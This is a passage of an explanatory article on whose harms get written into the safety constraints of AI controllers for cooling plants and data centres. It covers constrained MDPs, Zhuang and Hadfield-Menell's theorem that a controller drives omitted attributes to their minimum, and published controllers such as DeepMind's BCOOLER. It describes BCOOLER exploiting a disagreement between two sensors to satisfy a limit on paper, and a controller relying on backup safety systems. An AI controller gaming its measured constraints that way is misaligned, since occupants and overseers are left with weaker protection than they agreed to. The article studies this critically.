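# Whose harms are written into the safety constraints of industrial AI controllers

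## Safety constraints and the people they can leave out

An AI controller is a learned or AI-based system that adjusts physical equipment or recommends settings for it, such as a fan's speed, a valve's opening or the flow of fuel into a furnace. Most older automatic controllers use a fixed formula to hold one quantity near a target. An AI controller learns from data how a larger part of the plant responds, and searches for settings that serve a broader goal, such as using less electricity. Many of these systems rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial, guided by a numerical reward. They are still uncommon at industrial sites, which Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, attribute to the lack of any principled way to decide whether a trained controller is safe to switch on.

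Whether an AI controller stays within its safety limits is a separate question from whom those limits protect. People write the limits, and each one protects something in particular, such as a compressor, a technician, a family across the road, or a river.

The controller works in a cycle that can repeat many times a second or once an hour, depending on the plant. It reads the sensors, predicts the result of each available combination of settings, and discards any combination whose predicted result breaks a limit. It then picks the remaining combination with the highest predicted reward and either sends it to the equipment or shows it to the operator who supervises the plant from the control room. Some controllers instead use a trained network that outputs a single action and a filter that changes any forbidden action to the nearest permitted one.

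The protection a controller gives depends on people supplying the constraint set, which is the full list of limits, and a sensor or model for every quantity on that list. A controller with no microphone at the fence, and no estimate of the noise there, cannot discard a setting for being too noisy, however much anyone minds the noise.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually write this problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process has states (everything about the plant that matters right now), actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each thing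 that somebody wants to limit, and a threshold for each cost. The task is to find the policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average while keeping every average cost at or below its threshold:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

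Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c_i$ is the $i$-th cost, and $d_i$ is the threshold for that cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later steps count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes.

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note that a CMDP only keeps the expected cost low over many runs, so single violations can still occur. They consider this insufficient for most engineering systems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard if its threshold is set at the lowest achievable cost. Any higher threshold makes the constraint soft, because some runs can exceed it as long as others make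 up for them. In a plant, a hard constraint normally means a limit that must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of pressure in a chemical plant, where a single violation can cause an explosion or a leak.

The formula also doesn't specify $m$, the number of costs. A CMDP with one cost, for server temperature, is as well formed as one with twenty, and any guarantee that a policy is "safe" covers only the costs listed.

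### Where a harm can sit, and on whom it falls

Take noise at night. It can have one of five places in the running of a plant:

1. It can be a hard constraint. The controller discards every setting that breaks the limit, however much the setting would save.
2. It can be a term in a weighted objective, a single score that adds several goals with weights. Noise then lowers the score, and a large enough saving outweighs it.
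3. It can be the job of a separate safety system that acts whatever the controller is doing, such as a safety instrumented system, which shuts a process down when it crosses a dangerous limit.
4. It can be a permit limit outside the software: a legal ceiling, set by an authority, that the controller has no information about. Staff of the operating company, the firm or public body that runs the site and answers for it, have to watch the readings and step in.
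5. It can have no place at all.

The same harm can appear in several of these places at once. For instance, an engineer can copy a permit limit into the constraint set, so that the controller rejects settings that would violate it before applying them. A separate safety system is a poor substitute for building the limit into the controller. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, warn that a controller with no information about the limits may settle on solutions that rely on the backup system to prevent violations.

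The harm can fall on four groups: equipment, people on site, neighbours, and the environment, meaning air, water, wildlife and climate. Damage to equipment harms its owner, who has to pay for a burnt-out compressor. Neighbours are the main example of outside parties, meaning people affected by the site who don't own it, work there or buy from it.

The word "safety" does not reliably indicate which group a limit serves. Jang and colleagues tested their method partly on a simulated paper mill, whose "safety constraints" keep the weight of the paper within 2% of its target and the moisture within 1.5%. Those limits protect the mill's customers and its revenue, since a damp roll doesn't injure anyone at or near the mill. The test suite that Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues built limits joint angles, falls and the force on a robot's foot. They describe these limits as "intended to avoid self-harm",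 meaning harm the machine does to itself.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical data centre, a controller chooses among three cooling settings, A, B and C, for the next hour. From A to C, the settings rely less on chillers and more on big outdoor fans, so electricity use falls while the servers get warmer and the noise at the fence gets louder.

| Setting | Electricity | Temperature at the servers | Noise at the fence |
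|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 kWh | 24 °C | 45 dB |
| B | 85 kWh | 26 °C | 52 dB |
| C | 70 kWh | 29 °C | 58 dB |

With no constraints and an instruction to save electricity, the controller picks C. The operating company then adds a limit of 27 °C to protect its servers, which rules out C, so the controller picks B. B is 7 dB louder than A, but noise did not affect the choice. A hard limit of 50 dB at the fence would also rule out B and leave A, which uses 15 kWh more per hour than B.

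Suppose the company instead uses a weighted objective that adds a penalty of $w$ kWh for each decibel above 45. A still scores 100, while B now scores $85 + 7w$, so the controller picks A once $w$ exceeds about 2.1. But this protection fails if B saves enough energy. On a hot afternoon when B saves 30 kWh instead of 15, a penalty of 2.5 kWh per decibel adds only 17.5 kWh to its score, and the controller goes back to B, which the 50 dB limit would still forbid.

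A limit on the average, the kind a CMDP contains, works differently because individual hours can exceed it. If the 27 °C limit stays and the plain mean of the hourly noise readings must be no more than 50 dB, the controller can run B for five hours out of every seven and A for the other two. The mean is then exactly 50 dB, so the constraint holds, but the neighbours hear 52 dB most of the time.

Algorithms often find such a mixture by subtracting a multiplier times the limited quantity from the reward. They raise the multiplier while the policy exceeds its threshold and lower it when the policy is below the threshold. Kushwaha and colleagues call the multiplier the "price" of violating the constraint. In the example it settles at 15/7, or about 2.1 kWh per decibel, the same weight at which A and B tie. A weight and an average limit therefore use mostly the same arithmetic, but they differ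 in which number a person has to defend. Someone who sets a weight has to defend how many kilowatt-hours a decibel is worth, and the noise level follows from that, while someone who sets a limit has to defend the noise level, and the algorithm works out the multiplier.

### Externalities and omitted attributes

The controller can end up at B without anyone being hostile to the neighbours. If the servers overheat, the operating company pays. The noise is an externality, a harm from running the site that falls on people or nature rather than on the company. Injuries to workers are in between, because the company may pay compensation and lose working time while the worker bears the rest of the harm. On incentives alone, one would expect the company to set the 27 °C limit unprompted, but to set the 50 dB limit only when prompted by a permit, a lawsuit or a worried manager. However, a company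 that fears for its reputation may write the noise limit itself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a theoretical result on how bad it can be to leave something out of an objective. They model a human who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are finite, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The human gives a robot an objective that includes only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the robot keeps improving that objective as far as it can.

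Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If some unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The same thing happens in the data centre example, where B is the loudest setting that the temperature limit allows.

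A minimum may be tolerable, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their second theorem concerns when it is not. Choose any level of well-being $u$, however low. Optimising any incomplete objective will eventually leave the human at or below $u$ if two conditions hold:

- The states that are both possible and at least as good as $u$ form a compact set. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than $u$. This has to be true for every choice of $u$. Diminishing returns in every attribute are enough to secure it, given some technical assumptions.
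- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The second theorem does not seem to carry over to a cooling plant. Fans have a top speed, so the noise in the example can never exceed 58 dB, which is unpleasant but far from unlimited harm. The controller also chooses from a fixed menu of settings, whereas the robot in the model can keep reshaping the world. Some savings do the neighbours no harm, such as those from stopping two machines from working against each other, though these run out once that waste is gone. The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had similar reservations. One reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised the theorem as the claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists, and the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world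 settings. A plant that stores toxic gas comes closer to the theorem's assumptions, because the worst outcome for its neighbours is death.

For outside parties, there is a more awkward gap between the model and the plant. The model contains one human, who cares about all $L$ attributes. Leaving one out is therefore a mistake by the human's own standards, and the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose mostly depend on this. In one, the human inspects the world at regular intervals and either revises the objective or switches the robot off. They prove that this brings steady improvement for a while if the objective always includes the attributes the human currently cares about most, the robot wastes nothing, and it moves slowly compared with the inspections. But if the operating company takes the human's role and the missing attribute is a stranger's sleep, the company sees a lower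 electricity bill and cool servers at each inspection, so it has no reason to revise the objective and never corrects it. The first theorem still applies, because it depends only on which attributes the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present value. This would serve the neighbours better, because the plant could get no louder than it is now. But somebody still has to know that noise is worth measuring, and they concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid effects on a large and unknown set of attributes. They leave how to combine several people's preferences to future work.

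### Limits that nobody writes down

The theory describes an incomplete list of goals, but in practice a list of safety limits may not exist. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) observes that in many cases safety constraints "are assumed and are not even specified" by the people who run the system or manage the product. The 2020 follow-up repeats the sentence word for word. Neither paper offers a count or names a site, so this is testimony from researchers at Google and DeepMind and cannot support a percentage. They also note that violations are rare in a plant's logs, so old data seldom shows where the limits lie.

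The follow-up also lists reasons for setting constraints, which range from money, through keeping the system running and making it last, to the immediate physical safety of users and operators. These reasons cover equipment and people on site. Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors note that a badly controlled machine can damage its surroundings, but their physical examples are things like moving obstacles and the speed of a robot arm, and they do not mention neighbours.

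The newer surveys neither confirm nor contradict the observation, because they start from constraints that are already set. Kushwaha and colleagues define each threshold as "specified" and assume that at least one policy can meet all of them. They close with five open problems, which are avoiding every violation during training, acting on partial information, coordinating many controllers without a central one, handling competitors, and adapting to change. They don't include the question of where the thresholds come from. Bloor and colleagues, who write for chemical engineers, are more concrete and list constraints for safety, product quality, environmental regulations such as emission caps, and physical feasibility, such as the range of a valve. The environment is on this list through regulation, so someone outside the company had to write the limit first. It would be unfair to read too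 much into what the surveys leave out, since a survey of solution methods naturally takes the problem as given.

Stronger support comes from researchers who try to learn constraints because they are so hard to write down. Liu and colleagues survey methods that infer limits from the behaviour of experts. In their simplest illustration, a program compares the shortest route across a grid with the route an expert took. If the expert avoided a square on the shortest route, the program marks that square as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until its route matches the expert's. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, say that constructing constraints to reflect every safety requirement is too expensive and impractical. They instead ask people to compare pairs of recorded runs and label each run safe or unsafe, then fit a cost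 function to the answers. They also found that the standard model for fitting this function smooths away the long tail of real safety costs, which arises because one failure tends to set off others. The learned constraint is then too loose and allows dangerous policies.

These methods address the problem of unwritten limits, but they can miss harms that the people supplying the data overlook. If the control-room operators of the imaginary data centre have always run setting B at night, a program that studies their logs will find no noise limit, because they never kept to one. Comparisons are more promising here because people can judge two recordings of a cooling plant without knowing how to run it. An engineer could therefore ask nearby residents to compare them.

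## DeepMind's cooling controller at two large sites

Engineers at DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, ran into the problem of unwritten limits when they tested an AI controller called BCOOLER at two sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how they drew up the controller's constraints with the people who ran the buildings. It appears to be the fullest published account of writing such a list.

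The first site was a university, where one plant cooled several campus buildings. The second was a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A badly chosen limit could affect students, shop workers, residents and patients as well as machinery.

### The plant and the test

In a cooling plant of this kind, chillers cool water and pumps send it around the building, where fans blow air across the cold pipes and into the rooms. A second loop of water carries the heat to outdoor cooling towers, which release it mostly by evaporation. A fixed set of rules, the Sequence of Operations, normally determines how many chillers run and how cold they make the water.

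BCOOLER took over from those rules on alternate days. Its method is adapted from that of a controller that Gamble and Gao (2018) describe for Google's data centres. Every five minutes, BCOOLER sent 12 settings to the building management system, which applied them as long as a control-room operator had switched AI control on. BCOOLER therefore controlled the equipment rather than just advising staff, although the building management system ran its own safety checks and could change a setting before passing it on.

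Each test lasted three months, in the season between hot and cool weather. The two controllers ran on alternate days, so both had similar weather. The engineers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the complex, going by the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the sites. The engineers had tuned the ordinary rules before the test, so the saving over an average plant would probably be larger. The measured saving was larger in cool weather and at low demand, when the equipment has spare capacity and the controller has more options.

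### From 100,000 candidates to one action

BCOOLER's reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the plant's energy use, so anything else that mattered had to enter as a constraint. Action constraints limited settings, such as a chiller's target water temperature. Observation constraints limited sensor readings that result from those settings, such as the actual water temperature in the main pipe.

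At each step the program worked as follows:

1. It generated candidate actions, each a combination of the 12 settings. Even with only four values for each continuous setting there are about 10 million combinations. The program built them up one setting at a time and dropped any that broke an action constraint, which left about 100,000.
2. Ten neural networks, trained separately on the plant's own data, predicted the effects of each candidate over the next 15 minutes. They estimated the energy use and, for every constrained reading, the highest or lowest value it would reach.
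3. The program discarded each candidate that it expected to break an observation constraint. For a reading with an upper limit $u$, a candidate survived only if $\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$, where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree.
4. It scored the survivors by predicted energy use plus the disagreement about that, and normally chose the lowest score. In 5% of steps it instead subtracted the disagreement and picked at random, with better scores more likely, in order to learn about promising settings it had rarely tried.

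Suppose the main pipe has an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). A candidate with an average prediction of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.5 fails, because the sum is 45.1, while one with a prediction of 44.2 and the same standard deviation passes. If two passing candidates would use 300 and 295 kW, with standard deviations of 10 and 20 kW, the program normally picks the first, because 310 is lower than 315, but it favours the second when exploring.

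This limit is stricter than the average limit in a textbook constrained decision process, because the networks predict the worst reading in the window, so a cool ten minutes cannot make up for a warm five. But the filter depends entirely on those predictions. In early versions, the networks often predicted from the plant's current state alone, because the old rules had rarely varied the settings and the data showed little of their effect. Such a network predicts the same water temperature for every candidate, so its filter can't separate safe candidates from unsafe ones. The engineers caught the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking the prediction against what cooling experts expected. They fixed it mainly by choosing the networks' inputs more carefully and by training only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control.

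### Writing the list and loosening it

The final constraint set had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. The engineers drew on their earlier experience and on many discussions with Trane and the facility managers. The managers could immediately tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every possible problem in advance as mathematical inequalities, which was much harder. Luo and colleagues describe the process as slow and prone to error.

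Some of the inequalities were far from simple. One had this form:

$$t_1 \le \min\!\Big(h_3,\ 3+\max\!\big(h_1,\ \min\big(l_1,\ l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t_1$ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either sensor readings or values that the facility manager chose and could change. Luo and colleagues don't explain the formula's purpose, but it looks like a sliding target with a tolerance of 3 degrees. Suppose $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature, and the target for the water falls from 50 °F to 44 °F as $o_1$ rises from 50 °F to 80 °F. At 65 °F outside, the target is 47 °F and the water may reach 50 °F, unless the fixed ceiling $h_3$ is lower. A manager may have followed such a rule for years without seeing it written as a formula.

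The engineers also considered a weighted objective, which would have added a penalty for each violation to the energy score. They kept the limits as constraints instead, partly because they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values", that is, to decide how much energy each degree over a limit should be worth. The action constraints were hard constraints, because a program can always block a forbidden setting. For the observation constraints, the engineers accepted a small amount of violation, since weather and occupancy can push a reading over its limit whatever the controller does.

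Many limits that protect a machine can be written as limits on its settings, which the program can guarantee. The comfort of people in the building is always a result of the settings, so a limit that protects it directly has to apply to a reading, and the program does not guarantee limits on readings. BCOOLER met its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

The tests showed that some of the constraints were too strict. In some five-minute steps the filters removed every candidate action, so BCOOLER had nothing to send and control went back to the old rules. The engineers traced these failures to conflicting constraints and worked out with Trane and the managers which ones were necessary. They also routinely compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the old rules. Several times they found that the old rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen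 if its constraints had allowed it, and they relaxed those constraints too.

That seems reasonable, since it makes little sense to forbid a new controller to do what the old one did every day. But both checks can only detect a limit that is too tight. Engineers can see an empty list of actions or a missed saving, but a forgotten limit produces no error and may even improve the energy figures. The safeguard against missing limits was human judgement. DeepMind and Trane could each switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and it also disengaged automatically after a violation beyond the tolerated amount. Luo and colleagues mention no way for a tenant or a patient to trigger either.

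### Whom the printed limits protect

Luo and colleagues haven't published the full list of 83 constraints, but their paper gives the permitted range of each setting at one site and a few other limits in passing. They don't say whom each limit protects. The last column of this table gives the likely engineering reason for each limit.

| What is limited | Limit | Whom it probably protects |
|---|---|---|
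| Target for the water leaving each chiller | 40 to 52 °F (4 to 11 °C) | The chiller at the low end, where water could freeze; occupants at the high end |
| Water temperature in the main supply pipe | At most 45 °F (7 °C) in the example given | Occupants, who need cool and dry air |
| Pressure difference that drives the chilled water | 12.5 to 20 psi | Occupants far from the plant at the low end; pumps and valves at the high end |
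| Flow of water to the cooling towers | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute | Chillers and pumps |
| Target for the water from the cooling towers | 40 to 100 °F (4 to 38 °C) | Chillers |
| Switching chillers on and off | No more than once every 2 hours | Chillers |
| Sharing of running time among chillers | Balanced over several weeks | Chillers |

The rule on switching was difficult for BCOOLER to follow because its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, and turning a chiller off required predicting whether the others could handle the load for the next two hours. The engineers instead wrote a separate set of rules to decide the number of chillers. They also left the order in which the chillers turn on and off, which can change only every few weeks, out of BCOOLER's control. So at least one limit that protects equipment was important enough for the engineers to redesign the controller around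 it.

Occupants appear in the list only indirectly. None of the 12 settings is a room temperature, because BCOOLER controlled how cold the water was and how hard the plant pushed it, while other equipment controlled how much of that cooling each room received. Luo and colleagues state that comfort stayed the same because BCOOLER respected "the constraints set by the building managers". The managers' limits therefore serve both to protect comfort and as the evidence that it was protected. The paper reports no survey of occupants or consultation with tenants or patients. A clinic might well need different air from a shoe shop, but none of the limits in the paper is specific to the clinic, though the managers may have had it in mind when they chose their numbers.

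None of the published constraints concerns the neighbours, although one of BCOOLER's main ways of saving energy could affect them. It ran the cooling towers harder to supply the chillers with colder water, which saved more power at the chillers than the towers added. Towers that work harder usually have faster and louder fans. Luo and colleagues don't report noise, so we can't tell whether anyone nearby heard a difference or whether an unpublished constraint dealt with it. The environment benefited through the controller's objective rather than a constraint, because using less electricity lowers the bill and normally lowers emissions too.

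### Two thermometers that disagreed

The 45 °F limit applied to the reading of one sensor in the main supply pipe. Each chiller used a separate sensor at its own water outlet to reach its target temperature. The two sensors should have shown nearly the same temperature, but the chiller's sensor sometimes read 2 °F higher. When it did, a chiller with a target of 45 °F delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F.

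Warmer water takes less energy to make, so BCOOLER could save energy by keeping the water as close to the limit as possible. It learned from the data that it could set the chiller to 47 °F, because the main sensor would then show 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement. If the main sensor was right, it was one, because the chiller had been making water colder than required.

If instead the main sensor read 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F. The readings would satisfy the constraint and no alarm would sound, but the building would receive warmer water than the manager had agreed to. Luo and colleagues don't say which of the two sensors was wrong. In another example, they show a sudden jump after someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors, which suggests that those sensors had drifted. They add that the two readings can differ even when both sensors are accurate, because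 the sensors sit in slightly different places.

Such errors matter more when the controller optimises. Under the fixed rules, the disagreement had left an accidental margin of 2 °F, which BCOOLER used up. The engineers also found sensors that were stuck, gave physically impossible readings, or reported in different units from the constraint definitions. Anyone who agrees to a limit therefore also has to trust a particular sensor and the people who maintain it.

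### After the tests

There is no public record of BCOOLER itself spreading to many buildings. Rawat describes the evidence as two live experiments, not "a broad durable rollout". According to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022), Google had begun offering its cloud customers a similar service by July 2022, and former DeepMind staff had founded Phaidra to sell AI control to industrial sites.

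Trane continued with different technology, buying BrainBox AI in January 2025, according to ESG Post's *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites*. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports a saving of nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses where BrainBox AI's software controls heating and cooling by itself. In August 2026 Trane Technologies (2026) announced a newer controller, still exploratory, that saved up to 19% in early tests. The announcement lists limits that customers can adjust for each building, including comfort ranges, how often equipment switches on and off, and grid emissions, but does not specify who in a building chooses them.

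Two later research projects set very different constraints for similar equipment. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) describes a controller for the chillers that serve nine buildings at the University of Queensland. Musgrave and colleagues used expert knowledge to rank the constraints by seriousness, and the controller earns nothing for saving power until it has satisfied the hard ones. The two hard constraints are that the cooling supplied must match the buildings' demand and that the water must return from the buildings at between 6.56 and 14 °C. Musgrave and colleagues chose these two because they were the most difficult to satisfy in their experiments, a reason that concerns training rather than anyone's safety. The first does serve the occupants, since the plant must meet their demand, but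 no constraint refers to room temperature.

The controller for hotel cooling valves in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) does measure the air that people feel. Its objective gives comfort a weight of 0.4 and energy a weight of 0.6. A unit receives no comfort penalty while the temperature is within 0.5 °C of its target, and the full penalty at 2 °C away. The penalty stops growing there, so an error of 5 °C is penalized no more than one of 2 °C. For the small fan-coil units, the most numerous type, the objective includes only comfort.

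The valves in the same system have hard constraints. No command may move a valve by more than 10 percentage points in one five-minute step, and no learned part of the system can override this limit. Ali and colleagues clearly recognized the risk to guests, because they refused to reward energy use below the target, since a closed valve would then earn points "while comfort collapses". The controller has not yet affected guests because it has run only in shadow mode, logging advice that nobody carries out.

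### Whose comfort a comfort limit describes

A manager who sets a comfort limit usually has a standard to start from. Luo and colleagues cite Standard 55, from the American engineering society ASHRAE, for the range of temperature and humidity that a cooling system should maintain. The standard defines thermal comfort as "the condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal environment". Engineers translate that definition into temperatures using a model by the Danish engineer Ole Fanger, which predicts how a group of people would rate a room and what share of them would be dissatisfied. Its inputs are air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air movement, humidity, clothing, and metabolic rate (the heat a body produces).

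The physical idea behind it is a balance. *A Review on Human Comfort Factors, Measurements, and Improvements in Human–Robot Collaboration* gives the version in ASHRAE's handbook:

$$M - W = (C + R + E_{sk}) + (C_{res} + E_{res}) + (S_{sk} + S_{cr})$$

$M$ is the heat the body produces, and $W$ is the part that goes into mechanical work. The first bracket is the heat lost from the skin, the second is the heat lost through breathing, and the third is the heat that builds up in the skin and core. If $M$ is higher, the body has to lose more heat to stay in balance, so a cooler room feels right. Overestimating $M$ would therefore make rooms too cold.

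*Dynamics of metabolic rate in male individuals* (2022) traces the standard values for $M$ to work from 1967 that nobody challenged for nearly 50 years. The international version of the standard lists 58 watts per square metre of body surface for a relaxed seated person and 70 for an office worker.

Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015), in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, argued that these values describe an average man and may overstate women's heat production by up to 35%, a figure they cite from earlier work. In their own experiment, according to Science News' *Building standards aren’t to blame for chilly offices*, they measured 16 young women doing light office work in T-shirts and sweatpants, and found an average resting rate of 48 watts per square metre. The standard man, who is 40 years old and weighs 70 kg, produces 58, about 21% more. The women were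 comfortable between 23 and 26 °C. *Researchers suggest office thermostat settings biased against women* (2015) reports that van Hoof, commenting in the same issue of the journal, noted that the sample was too small for real conclusions.

Bjarne Olesen, a former chair of the Standard 55 committee, replied in Pro Builder that the basic research had used more than 1,000 subjects, half of them women. An article in the journal of REHVA, the federation of European heating and ventilation associations, gives the average preferred temperatures: 25.4 °C for 488 men and 25.8 °C for 488 women, all wearing the same clothes and doing the same seated work. In another study, with 32 men and 32 women, the averages were 25.0 and 25.1 °C. The article also points out that Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt took their figure for men from the literature, when they could have measured 16 men in the same room.

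If the model calculates comfort from physics, a wrong metabolic number for women gives a wrong temperature for women. The REHVA article denies that the standards work this way. It describes the number as a label for a kind of activity, used in a formula that researchers fitted to the votes of real men and women. Because women voted in those experiments, the fitted formula already reflects the difference in the heat they produce, and lowering the number without refitting the formula would count that difference twice. This is a good reply about the average preferred temperature. It is weaker for people far from the average, since one formula fitted to everyone's votes gives little information about them.

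Later experiments support the physiology better than the conclusion about thermostats. *Sex differences in metabolic rate at different activity levels* (2023) found that women had a lower resting rate than men even after adjustment for body surface, and that the measured rates were below the standard values. *Implications of lower indoor temperatures* found that people who feel the cold easily had an 18% lower resting rate than people who don't. It also found that the temperature that feels neither warm nor cool differed between the sexes by only 0.9 °C, though this was more than in the old studies. Sabit and Khovalyg (2026), in *Personalized Metabolic Rates Vs. ISO Standards*, argue against using fixed values for anyone, because metabolic rate varies with the time of day, meals and the individual. Kingma has since told National Geographic that men's and women's preferences overlap hugely,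 and that differences in clothing and activity matter more than metabolism.

Even so, the evidence suggests that women are more often too cold in offices than men are. *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort* (Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 US office buildings and found that 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, against the standard's limit of 20%. Women made up nearly two-thirds of the dissatisfied, and their odds of being dissatisfied were about 1.8 times those of men. Men made up only 24% of the dissatisfied respondents who felt too cold in summer. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the buildings were not a random sample, but a separate analysis of Twitter messages about cold offices supported the same conclusion.

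Their explanation is that offices are colder than the standard recommends. A 2009 study of 100 office buildings, which both Science News and the REHVA article cite, found an average of 22.9 °C in summer, lower than the 23.4 °C in winter. The ordinary European range for offices in summer is 23 to 26 °C, the same range in which Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt's 16 women were comfortable. So building managers could help many of these women most quickly by following the standard. But the standard's limit of 20% dissatisfied doesn't specify who the 20% are, so a building could meet it with most of the discomfort falling on one group.

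The only limit on delivered water temperature that Luo and colleagues print is a ceiling, which guards against rooms that are too warm. The lower ends of the ranges seem to be there to protect the equipment. If a manager keeps an office at 21 °C, BCOOLER will supply the cold water for it using as little energy as it can and satisfy every constraint, but none of those constraints protects the people who find 21 °C too cold.

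The cold workers and the company that pays for the electricity may want the same thing here. *Correcting the 120 watt assumption* reports 96 computer simulations of buildings whose designers had assumed 120 watts of body heat per person. Replacing that figure with a more realistic 93 watts cut yearly energy use for heating and cooling by 4 to 10% without adding discomfort. When the controls also adjusted to predicted comfort, the saving rose to 12% and the comfort gap between men and women halved. These savings are similar in size to those in the BCOOLER tests, though they are simulated and energy is counted differently.

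## Data-centre cooling: server temperature, water and neighbours

A data centre's cooling system mainly has to keep servers, rather than people, at a suitable temperature. Google, Meta and a team at Tsinghua University have each let an AI controller run part of such a system, and each has published some account of the controller's limits. These accounts are shorter than the one for BCOOLER, DeepMind's cooling controller at two large sites. They cover different equipment, and only Meta's includes saving water as a goal.

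### Limits at Google, Meta and a Chinese data centre

In 2016, Google began using a system that recommended settings, which staff then applied by hand. The staff found this too much work, and *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google then let the AI controller act directly. Every five minutes, the controller considers the settings that satisfy a set of safety constraints and chooses those with the lowest predicted energy use. BCOOLER later adapted this method.

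Staff at the data centres define those constraints. The controller chooses settings that satisfy them, and the local control system at the site then checks those settings against its own constraints. Control-room operators can also switch out of AI control at any time. The second check guards against a fault in the cloud software or in the message it sends, but it can't protect anyone whom both sets of constraints omit. Gasparik and colleagues publish neither set, and they don't mention water use, noise or peak load on the local grid.

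The saving, measured as electricity per unit of cooling, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These percentages apply only to cooling energy, which is part of a data centre's total. The baseline was the plant's own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for some of the improvement. Google had deliberately kept the controller within a narrow range of settings and planned to widen the range for larger savings.

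Since 2021, Meta has piloted reinforcement learning in one of its data-centre regions to decide how much air to blow through the servers. The buildings draw in outside air, cool it with evaporating water when it is too hot, and add moisture when it is too dry. The air must stay between 65 and 85 °F (18 and 30 °C), with a relative humidity between 13 and 80%. The controller, which was trained in a simulator, sets only the airflow and can't change these limits. Meta also wanted to limit how much the air warms on its way to the servers, since too little airflow lets hot exhaust leak back. On average, the supply fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water, while temperatures stayed within their limits.

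Meta describes its goal as saving both energy and water, but it doesn't publish the reward function, so the weight on water is unknown. The 4% water saving might have occurred even if that weight were zero, because the site adds water to the air it takes in during hot or dry weather, and taking in less air uses less water.

As part of their operating envelope, data centres keep humidity above a minimum to prevent static discharge in the equipment (Masanet, 2026, *Estimating data center water use*). Keeping to this limit protects the servers but requires the site to evaporate water on dry days.

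*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. The controller set the fan speed and chilled-water valve of each air-cooling unit. It learned only from past logs, because trial and error at the site was too risky. The operating company let it control four units per room at first, then six, and finally all 10 or 11.

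Zhan and colleagues state two temperature limits. Air in the cold aisles, the corridors from which servers draw their air, has to stay at or below 25 °C, which they call standard practice in the industry. Air leaving each cooling unit has to stay below a threshold that they added after consulting engineers at the site, and whose value they don't give. Both limits enter the reward as weighted penalties:

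$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,T_n-25}\big)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,L_m-\rho}\big)$$

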